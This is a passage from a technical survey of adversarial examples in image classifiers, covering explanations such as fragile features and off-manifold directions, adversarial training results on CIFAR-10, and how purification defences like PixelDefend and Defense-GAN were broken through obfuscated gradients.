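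To test this, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold around each picture with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them. They then split PGD changes into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part alone was almost enough to change the label, while the part along the manifold barely affected the output. When they restricted the attack to the manifold, it needed much larger changes, and those changes made sense to a person. On CIFAR-10, for example, the attack turned a plane into a bird by colouring it and shortening its wings. The manifold estimate is approximate, so these results are better evidence of a tendency than of a strict rule.

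Of these accounts, this one favours purification most, because a purifier that returned each picture to the manifold would also return it to the correct side of the boundary. The purifier would have to be very precise, though, because if the boundary is a tiny distance from every picture, a tiny leftover change in the wrong direction is enough to cause an error. The account is also consistent with the noise control. Most directions in input space point away from the manifold, so random noise also moves pictures off it, but rarely across the boundary.

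### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the clean distribution itself. They define a feature as any function h that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

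E[y · h(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E is the average over the clean distribution. A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after the attacker has done their worst:

E[min over allowed δ of y · h(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature can be useful without being robust. Fine textures might reliably predict "cat" in natural photographs, but an attacker could reverse them with changes too small to see. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't penalize a classifier for using fragile features.

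The main evidence is an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. For each training picture, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class, made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary classifier assigned the picture to that class, and then relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog with an imperceptible change might now be labelled "cat", so the dataset looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new classifier from scratch on this dataset and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

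| How they chose the target class | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No relabelling (ordinary training) | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| At random for each picture | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| The same target for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The new classifier was never trained on a correctly labelled dog, so whatever it learned about dogs came from the adversarial changes, and that knowledge worked on real dogs. The lowest accuracies are the most convincing. If every dog is labelled "cat", a dog's visible features point to the wrong answer, and a classifier that relied on them would do worse than guessing. With random targets, a small part of the accuracy could come from visible features that the attack slightly altered. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found some leakage of this kind.

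In the reverse experiment, they built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggests that the vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the training method.

If this account is right, the classifier errs because it correctly learned from clean pictures that these fine patterns usually mean "cat". The altered picture may still be improbable, since dogs rarely have the fine patterns of cats, but that is a side effect of the attack and not the reason it works.

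Fragile features don't account for every adversarial input. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't use them, and that a new classifier trained on these learns nothing useful. Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of the relabelling experiment. In their account, the attack moves each picture across the old network's boundary. A new network trained on the moved pictures then bends its own boundary back towards the original position, so the two networks end up with similar boundaries. They don't think this necessarily contradicts the fragile-features explanation, and they suggest that fragile features may correspond to directions off the manifold.

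A clear advantage of the fragile-features explanation is that it accounts for why an attack on one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled pictures, and the types that learned most from them were also the types the original attacks fooled most often. Shamir and colleagues list the transfer of attacks between networks as their main open problem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause.

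### A worked example

An example based on *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how fragile features could defeat even a perfect purifier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one sturdy feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has 10,000 weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and variance 1.

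A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the sum of the weak features predicts it very well. When y = +1, the sum has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. Its sign is correct unless the sum falls at least three standard deviations below its mean, so the sign gives the correct label 99.87% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. For an input with y = +1, the attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.06, so its mean becomes −0.03. The weak features then have the same distribution as in clean inputs with y = −1. The sturdy feature changes too little to switch sign.

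To compare the evidence from each kind of feature, take the natural logarithm of how much more probable the features are under one label than under the other. The unit is the nat. A weak feature with value x contributes

½(x + 0.03)² − ½(x − 0.03)² = 0.06x

in favour of +1. Before the attack, the weak features together favour the correct label by 0.06 × 300 = 18 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 6. After the attack, they favour the wrong label by 18 nats, a factor of about 66 million. The sturdy feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 nats, a factor of 19. When it is correct, the wrong label still leads by about 15 nats.

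| Features the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak features only | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| All features, weighted by the evidence | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| Sturdy feature only | 95% | 95% |

Suppose a purifier knows the clean distribution exactly and can always find the most probable input within 0.06 of the one it receives. It can't reverse the sturdy feature, which would take a change of 2. It can move the weak features towards typical values for either label, but they already look typical of the wrong one. The most probable input it can reach for the wrong label therefore has a log-probability about 14 nats higher, on average, than the most probable one for the right label. The gap is still about 7 nats if the purifier can change each feature ten times as much as the attacker can. The purifier therefore returns an input that is more probable than the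 one it received but still has the wrong label.

The sturdy feature disagrees with the weak ones in about 95% of attacked inputs, compared with about 5% of clean inputs. A test for that disagreement would detect most attacks, but it wouldn't show which features to trust. When they disagree, the weak features are nearly always right in clean data, but under attack the sturdy feature is. A model of the clean distribution can't determine which to trust, because that depends on whether there is an attacker.

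A purifier that instead set all the weak features to zero would succeed. A classifier that uses all the features would then have to rely on the sturdy one and would get 95% accuracy. This purifier works by destroying the information that the attacker can manipulate, and it makes the input less typical of the clean distribution.

### How far the example applies to images

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this model, the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy against this attack, and one with at least 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. For slightly stronger weak features, they also show that a standard linear classifier gets less than 1% robust accuracy from ordinary training and 95% from adversarial training. They conclude that adversarial training is "necessary" in this setting. That is too strong if it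 means that no other method would work, because ignoring the weak features also gives 95% robust accuracy. On MNIST, they similarly produced a robust classifier through ordinary training on only the more predictive features. A defender needs to know which features the attacker can reverse, and adversarial training is one way to identify them.

Stutz and colleagues object that the attack in this model changes the true label. Under the clean distribution, the shifted input is far more likely to have the label −1, so on their definition it isn't adversarial. The example avoids this objection only by stipulating that the attack leaves the label unchanged. With photographs, a person's judgement fixes the label, and the example doesn't show that the true distribution of photographs would make a different label more probable after an attack.

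The outcome also depends on how accurate the features are assumed to be. The sturdy feature is wrong 5% of the time, which is high for something like an animal's overall shape. If it were wrong only once in a billion inputs, it would contribute about 21 nats, and the same purifier would usually recover the correct label. The weak features may also be too accurate. They reach 99.87% accuracy without the sturdy feature, while the relabelled pictures gave at most 63.3% on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar artificial setting in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

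Evidence from real networks is mixed on whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller changes could fool the more accurate ones. Stutz and colleagues reply that those models differ in design and training. When they kept the model the same and only added training data, it became more accurate without becoming easier to attack.

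The example differs from images most in how probable the attacked inputs are. Its log-probabilities vary by about 70 nats from one clean input to the next, so a rank test like PixelDefend's would not detect the 2.9 nats lost when the sturdy feature disagrees. On CIFAR-10, that test gave clearly low p-values to the attacks Song and colleagues tried. Those attacks must therefore change the images in some way besides making them resemble the other class. A purifier may be able to remove that additional change, but it won't necessarily remove the part that changes the label.

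## What does training on adversarial inputs do?

Adversarial training targets the part of an attack that changes the predicted label. Whatever the attacker exploits during training raises the loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower it.

### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights, written θ, that minimise the average loss on clean pictures. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

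min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

E is the average over the clean distribution, and δ is any change within the budget ε. The inner maximum is an attack on the network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. Nobody can solve either part exactly for a neural network, so training alternates between approximations. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels out of 255, one step went like this:

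1. Take a batch of clean pictures with their labels.
2. Move each picture to a random point within the budget, then run seven steps of PGD, each of 2 levels, against the network as it currently stands.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered pictures and the original labels, and adjust the weights.
4. Discard the altered pictures and attack the adjusted network with the next batch.

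Step 3 treats the altered pictures as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions don't quite hold here, because their networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In their experiments, the loss on adversarial inputs still fell steadily.

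For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so the worst attack reduces the score for the correct label by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A feature therefore gets a nonzero weight only if it favours the correct label by more than ε on average. In the earlier example with one sturdy feature, the weak features averaged 0.03 and the attacker could move each of them by 0.06, so adversarial training would give them no weight.

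Deep networks have no such formula. PGD might miss the worst change, in which case a low training loss would overstate the network's robustness. To see how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues took five pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each picture. The attacks ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD.

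### The attack changes with the model

The case for purification treats adversarial inputs as coming from a distribution of their own. But even with one attack method and one budget, that distribution depends on the network under attack. Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on three sets of pictures, all made with seven-step PGD and a budget of 8 levels:

| Network that the attack targeted | Accuracy of the adversarially trained network |
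|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 87.3% |
| A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| A separate copy with adversarial training | 64.2% |
| The network itself | 50.0% |

The pictures made against the ordinary network did almost no damage. If a defender collected such pictures once and trained on them, the new network would handle those pictures, but an attacker could find new changes that fool it. Adversarial training therefore has to generate new inputs at every step.

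Cascade adversarial training, a 2018 method, reuses some of its adversarial inputs. Its designers attack one network with an iterative method, add the results to the training set, and train a second network on that set, generating new adversarial inputs only with one-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network trained this way to 15% with a budget of about 4 levels. In the same study, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy with twice that budget. Reusing inputs may not be the main reason for the lower accuracy, because one-step attacks also have a serious problem.

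### Why one-step attacks can fail as training data

FGSM needs one gradient per picture, so it takes the least compute to train on. Song and colleagues compared three versions of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, again with a budget of 8 levels. BIM stands for "basic iterative method".

| Training | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 15% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
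| On FGSM inputs | 91% | 91% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| On BIM inputs | 87% | 52% | 32% | 48% | 42% |

The second network looks robust when tested only with FGSM, but it does hardly better than the undefended one against the other attacks. Even the FGSM results showed a sign of the problem, because the network scored 88% with a budget of 2 levels but 91% with budgets of 8 and 16. An attacker with 16 levels can choose to use only 2, so accuracy under the strongest attack can't rise with the budget. FGSM was failing to find changes that would have worked.

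Training can lower the loss on FGSM inputs either by making the network robust or by making FGSM a bad attack on that network. Athalye and colleagues mention networks that learn gradients pointing in the wrong direction. Mądry and colleagues describe another shortcut, called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute a very restricted set of changes, so the network can learn to recognise the label from the change itself. PGD's random start and repeated steps make these shortcuts harder to learn.

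How well one-step training works depends on the budget. If the budget is small enough, the loss is nearly a straight line across it, and one step finds almost the same change as many steps. Better one-step methods can extend this range. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tests one such method, N-FGSM, on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes). N-FGSM adds noise to the picture before the single step. With a budget of 8/255, it reached 22.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 23.8% for ten-step PGD training. With a budget of 32/255, it fell to 0%, while PGD training kept 4.1%. One-step training can therefore be useful, but the defender has to check it with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

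### Has anyone broken it?

Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences they examined, but not Mądry and colleagues' defence. Their attacks succeeded on some inputs, as Mądry and colleagues had said attacks would, and they state that their results do not invalidate the original claims. They found no sign of obfuscated gradients. An iterative attack reduced the network's accuracy to 45.8%, compared with 56.1% for a one-step attack, and attacks made on the network itself did more damage than attacks made on a copy. Both results are expected when gradients are useful to the attacker.

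Later attacks have lowered the network's measured accuracy under attack from 45.8% in the original paper to 44.04% on RobustBench. This is an unusually small drop for a defence from 2018. Standard gradient attacks work as designed on an adversarially trained network, so the original evaluation was already nearly accurate.

### What it costs

The network that kept 45.8% accuracy under attack classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Across the CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel compared at this budget, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.6 points relative to an undefended network of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet, at half the budget, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of Bunzel's comparisons across all datasets use a similar design because nobody had published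 a figure for the exact one. With only exact matches, the average loss is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

Many newer networks use a different loss, called TRADES, which makes the compromise adjustable:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over allowed δ of K(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term rewards correct labels on clean pictures. K measures how much the attack changes the network's output probabilities, and β sets how much that counts. Raising β does not always produce the expected trade-off of lower clean accuracy for more robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.2% to 70.7%.

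Adversarial training also takes more computation than ordinary training, because every attack step needs its own pass through the network and back. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Faster methods exist, and three RobustBench entries that focus on them score between 43.2% and 44.8%, about the same as Mądry and colleagues' network but far below the current best.

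The network also has to be larger, because a boundary that stays a fixed distance from every training picture is more complicated than one that only separates the classes. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every picture the same label, although the same networks learned the task well from clean pictures.

### Why robustness needs more data

A small calculation shows why a robust classifier can need more examples than an accurate one. Suppose each input has 10,000 features. For the label +1, each feature averages either 0.2 or −0.2, with random noise of standard deviation 1. For the label −1, the averages have the opposite signs. The learner isn't given these signs, so it reverses the sign of the training examples labelled −1, averages all the examples, and uses the averages as weights.

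With a single training example, the weights are mostly noise. The score of a new input still favours the correct label by 400 on average, with a standard deviation of about 102, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. The noise does little harm because its effects on a random input mostly cancel.

A classifier trained on one example is accurate on clean inputs, but an attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can exploit every weight, including the noisy ones. The weights' absolute values add up to about 8,140, so the attack lowers the score by 814 and the classifier gets almost every input wrong. With ten training examples, much of the noise averages out and the sum falls to about 3,010. The attack then lowers the score by only 301, which leaves a lead of 99 with a standard deviation of 37, and robust accuracy is above 99%.

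Real networks show a related problem called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. Its robust accuracy on test pictures peaked just after the hundredth pass through the training data, when training first switched to smaller weight adjustments, and then fell as training continued. Common remedies are to stop training near the peak or to train on more pictures.

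### Generated training pictures

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and much of the progress since 2018 has come from adding more. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) scored 59.53% on RobustBench. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), which also used extra data, reached 65.87%. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) replaced the extra data with 100 million pictures from generative models and reached 66.10%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 70.69% with 50 million pictures from a better diffusion model.

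These networks also differ in size and training method, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the data. Wu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They trained the same network, a vision transformer, with different shares of generated pictures from a pool of 50 million, and attacked it with 40-step PGD:

| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
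| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated pictures improved both the clean and robust accuracy of vision transformers, which suggests that part of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training comes from a shortage of data rather than an unavoidable trade-off. The gain would probably be smaller for other networks, because vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data.

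Surprisingly, the network in the last row did nearly as well without training on any real photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a different type of network entirely on generated pictures, and it reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. A generator can't add information about the clean distribution that wasn't in its own training data. It probably helps by giving the attacker millions of new starting points, so the network can't just memorise how to resist attacks on 50,000 pictures.

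These defenders use the same kind of model as a purifier, but they use it before training ends. Better models of the clean distribution therefore account for some of the improvement of the best adversarially trained networks over earlier ones. This makes it hard to treat the choice between adversarial training and purification as a choice between adversarial inputs and generative models.

### The best results so far

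Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how to spend a given amount of computation. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures, using seven versions of the generated data that differed in quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss:

Loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. β is a fitted exponent here, unrelated to the β in TRADES. Both B and E depend on the quality of the generated pictures. The fit implied that, with good pictures, network size and data should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record holder was too large for its dataset. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more pictures with the same total computation, scored 71.59%, compared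 with 70.69% for the older network.

Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. In early April 2026, it was still first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, though the leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026. Bunzel lists 75.28% for a later network, which is the same network with an added operation, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in its internal values. That figure is its accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack that replaces MeanSparse's gradient with a more useful approximation lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly less than the network gets without MeanSparse.

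Wu and colleagues reported a higher score in 2025. Their larger vision transformer reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean pictures after 10,000 epochs of training. They ran the evaluation themselves, and the result is not on the leaderboard. An ordinary vision transformer shouldn't be especially hard to evaluate with AutoAttack, so the figure is plausible, but it needs independent confirmation. If confirmed, it would be a gain of only 1.3 points since 2024.

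Scores on CIFAR-100 are much lower. The best network on RobustBench has 42.66%, and Wu and colleagues report 44.07%.

### Is there a ceiling?

According to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, more computation will not solve the problem, because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% even with unlimited generated pictures of perfect quality. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or by their estimate 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

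This extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude. The formula also assumes some ceiling, because it includes a constant E that scale cannot remove. But the value of E came from the data, and a second formula that treated picture quality differently gave a similar value. The cost estimate also assumes today's training methods, and a better method could change it completely.

To find out what the remaining errors might be, three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. They were right about 64% of the time. If people would also correctly label every attacked picture that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

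The researchers classed 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid, meaning that people could no longer recognise what the original label described. In some, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition. In others, it had drawn something new, and most of the people confidently gave the same wrong answer as the network. With the invalid pictures removed from the test, the network scored 79.49% and the people 96.46%.

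The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because three people from the team that built the network are a small and unusual sample, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 pictures. The attack targeted the network, not the people, so the study doesn't measure how robust human vision is. It does show that a budget of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change what a person sees, at least when the attacked network is fairly robust. A classifier that gives such a picture a new label may be right, even though the benchmark counts the new label as an error.

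That accounts for only part of the gap. The network also misclassified 1,902 pictures that people could still recognise, about 19% of the test set.

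## How did PixelDefend and Defense-GAN work, and did they hold?

Purification seemed to avoid most of the drawbacks of adversarial training, because a defender can put a purifier in front of a classifier that already works. In 2017 and 2018, several groups built purifiers from generative models and reported high accuracy under attack. Other researchers then attacked the purifier and classifier together, and the defenses lost most of that accuracy.

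### Compression, blurring and autoencoders

The simplest purifiers transform the image without modelling the distribution of clean images. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, and adversarial changes often consist of such detail. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. An ImageNet defence that Athalye and colleagues examined included both methods, along with cropping and rescaling. It also included two more elaborate methods. One drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly, and the other rebuilds the picture from patches of clean pictures. The best of the five kept more than 60% accuracy against the strongest attack the defence's designers used.

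Song and colleagues tested feature squeezing, a similar method that reduces the number of colours and then blurs the picture slightly. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8 levels, it raised a ResNet's accuracy from 0% to 78% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but accuracy stayed at 0% against the basic iterative method (BIM). The Carlini-Wagner attack makes small changes that only just push a picture across the decision boundary, so a little blurring can undo them. Blurring didn't undo BIM's changes, which use as much of the budget as possible.

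*MagNet* (Meng, 2017) replaced these fixed operations with autoencoders. An autoencoder trained only on clean pictures should reconstruct clean pictures well and others badly, so MagNet rejects any input that differs too much from its reconstruction. A second detector compares the classifier's outputs on the input and the reconstruction, which should nearly agree for a clean picture. If an input passes both detectors, an autoencoder reconstructs it and the classifier labels the reconstruction.

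MagNet was not designed to withstand a white-box attacker. When Meng ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the autoencoder and classifier together, every attack succeeded. Meng proposed training several autoencoders and picking one at random for each input, relying on secrecy much as a cipher relies on a secret key. This raised accuracy from 0% to 80% against an attacker who knew the classifier and that MagNet was in use, but didn't have the autoencoders' weights.

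Autoencoders make poor secret keys because those trained for the same task on similar data make similar mistakes. An attacker can therefore learn about the defender's autoencoder by studying others, whereas trying other keys on a good cipher reveals nothing about the right one. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained 32 autoencoders and looked for changes that fooled all of them. These changes also fooled the defender's autoencoders 99% of the time on MNIST and every time on CIFAR-10. The average L2 size of the change rose only from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

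The same paper also broke APE-GAN, a GAN-based purifier trained on FGSM inputs. The attack succeeded every time, and the purifier moved the attacked pictures even further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

### PixelDefend: looking for a more probable picture nearby

PixelDefend uses the same PixelCNN that Song and colleagues used to test whether a picture was improbable. Given an input X, the purifier looks for the most probable picture X* close to it:

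maximise p(X*) subject to |X* − X| ≤ ε_defend for every colour value

Here p is the probability that PixelCNN assigns. On CIFAR-10, ε_defend was 16 levels, twice the attacker's main budget of 8, so the original picture is always within the purifier's range. But the purifier might also move the attacked picture further from the original. If the attack and the purifier change a value in the same direction, that value can end up 24 levels from the original.

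Nobody can solve this problem exactly, because there are too many pictures within the limit. Song and colleagues tried a standard gradient method from many random starting points, but it usually made the picture less probable, so they used a greedy procedure instead. PixelDefend goes through the picture row by row, one colour value at a time. For each value, PixelCNN gives a probability for each of the 256 possible levels, based on the values already purified. PixelDefend then picks the most probable level within 16 of the input level.

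Choosing the most probable value at each step doesn't always give the most probable picture. Suppose a picture has only two values. The first is dark with probability 60% and light with probability 40%. After a dark value, the most probable second value has a probability of 30%, and after a light one it has a probability of 90%. The greedy procedure chooses dark and gets a pair with a probability of 18%, but starting with light could have given a pair with a probability of 36%. In a small test on FGSM pictures, the procedure made them considerably more probable, but still less probable than clean pictures.

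These are the CIFAR-10 results with an attack budget of 8 levels. VGG is another common type of image network.

| Classifier and purifier | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet, PixelDefend | 85% | 46% | 46% | 80% | 78% |
| Ordinary VGG, PixelDefend | 82% | 62% | 61% | 76% | 79% |
| ResNet trained on FGSM inputs, PixelDefend | 88% | 68% | 69% | 85% | 84% |
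| ResNet trained on FGSM inputs, adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 70% | 70% | 81% | 80% |

The paper's headline claim is that PixelDefend raises accuracy under the strongest attack from 32% to 70%. The 32% is the accuracy of a ResNet trained on BIM inputs, with no purifier. The 70%, in the last row, is for PixelDefend combined with one-step adversarial training. PixelDefend with an ordinary ResNet reached 46%.

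Still, the combination did much better than either part. Without the purifier, the ResNet trained on FGSM inputs had 0% accuracy under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Song and colleagues suggest that purified images still contain some of the attack, and that an adversarially trained network tolerates it. Even if the 70% had held, it couldn't have shown that robustness is possible without training on adversarial inputs.

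The adaptive version leaves a picture alone if PixelCNN assigns it a high enough probability, which protects clean accuracy. The cut-off for CIFAR-10 was 3.2 bits per dimension, while clean test pictures averaged 3.0. Song and colleagues chose it by checking how low they could set it without making the strongest attack more effective. They acknowledge that this makes the adaptive version dependent on the attack. On CIFAR-10 the adaptation added only a point or two, so it doesn't explain the 70%. But it gives an attacker an obvious target, since any adversarial picture that scores below 3.2 bits reaches the classifier unpurified.

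A bigger problem is that the attacks in the table were grey-box attacks, which used the classifier's weights but ignored the purifier.

### Defense-GAN: replacing the picture with a generated one

PixelDefend keeps every colour value close to the input. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, instead discard the input and classify a generated picture that resembles it. They train a GAN on clean pictures. Its generator G turns a short list of random numbers, z, into a picture. To classify an input x, Defense-GAN looks for

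z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes G(z*) to the classifier. The hope is that the generator can reproduce almost any clean picture but can't reproduce adversarial changes, since it never learned to draw them.

The search for z* starts from 10 random points and takes 200 gradient steps from each. Accuracy depends on both numbers. In one MNIST test with 100 steps, clean accuracy rose from 70% with one starting point to 99.7% with 20, because a search from a single point often got stuck on a poor match.

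Taking more steps improved clean accuracy too, but eventually made the defence worse. Samangouei and colleagues measured this with FGSM inputs made against a substitute classifier:

| Gradient steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

With enough search steps, the generator begins to reproduce some of the attack, so the purifier depends partly on stopping before it finds the closest match.

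The main white-box tests used four classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format. This table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four:

| Dataset and attack | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Training on FGSM inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 96–99% | 8–19% | 6–79% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 92–99% | 2–4% | 1–28% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 63–90% | 9–17% | 14–80% |

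The FGSM budget was 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is large enough to make some clothing hard for a person to recognise. In each row, Defense-GAN scored lowest with the classifier that was also the least accurate on clean pictures. On photographs of faces, where the classifier had to predict gender, accuracy with Defense-GAN was between 75% and 82% under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The comparison with adversarial training is unfair because the baseline was trained only on FGSM inputs, and a network can learn to make that attack fail without becoming robust. Samangouei and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generalises badly to other attacks, but they tested only this weak form of it.

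As Athalye and colleagues point out, the Carlini-Wagner attack also had no limit on the size of the change, so every classifier's accuracy should have fallen to 0%. The adversarially trained networks came close to that. Defense-GAN's 92–99% is suspicious because it suggests that the attack wasn't working.

### Why both groups expected attacks to fail

The PixelDefend and Defense-GAN papers both consider an attacker who targets the whole system, and both describe such an attack as very difficult.

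Song and colleagues gave three reasons why PixelDefend should be hard to attack. First, when they wrote out its whole procedure as one differentiable network and ran BIM on it, the network was so deep that the gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original pictures unchanged. The attack also took about 10 hours to process 100 pictures. Second, they had already found that gradient methods couldn't maximise the probability PixelCNN assigns to a picture, and they expected an attacker to have the same trouble. Third, PixelCNN and the classifier are trained separately, so a change that makes a picture more probable should have little to do with a change that makes the classifier err, and it should be hard to fool both at once.

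Samangouei and colleagues relied on the search for z* to hinder attackers. An attacker who wants the gradient of the whole system has to trace the effect of each colour value through 200 gradient steps, which takes more computation as the number of steps grows. As evidence, they noted that one MNIST classifier's accuracy under white-box FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200. But more steps also make clean pictures easier to recognise. In their test of another classifier, clean accuracy rose by about 6 points over the same range, so the longer search may have added little robustness.

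Most of these reasons imply that a useful gradient is hard to compute, not that adversarial inputs are rare. Only the argument about separate training implies that they are rare, and it is weak. Gong and colleagues' detector was also a separate network from the classifier it protected, yet Carlini and Wagner easily found changes that fooled both. Slowing an attack down doesn't give much protection either. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten times as long to attack as another is no more robust if the attacks succeed equally often.

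### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can obfuscate its gradients.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because some operation isn't smooth. Suppose a purifier rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 8. Moving a value from 101 to 102 changes nothing after rounding, so the gradient is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 8 levels can still move it to the next multiple of 8, so the attack is still possible.

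*Stochastic gradients* come from random choices. If the purifier crops each picture at random, a gradient computed for one crop may be wrong for the next.

*Vanishing and exploding gradients* occur when a long chain of computation repeatedly shrinks or enlarges the gradient until it is too small or too large to use. PixelDefend purifies 3,072 colour values in sequence, so if each step shrank the gradient by only 1%, about 4 parts in 100 trillion of it would remain at the end.

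Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the change don't always succeed.
- Random search finds adversarial inputs that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

Defense-GAN's own results contain two of these. First, the unlimited Carlini-Wagner attack mostly failed. Second, for all four classifiers on both datasets, FGSM inputs made against a substitute model (black-box) did more damage than those made with full knowledge of the defence (white-box), which should have done at least as much. On Fashion-MNIST, for instance, the first classifier's accuracy was 88% under the white-box attack but between 48% and 59% under the black-box attacks, with the same perturbation limit.

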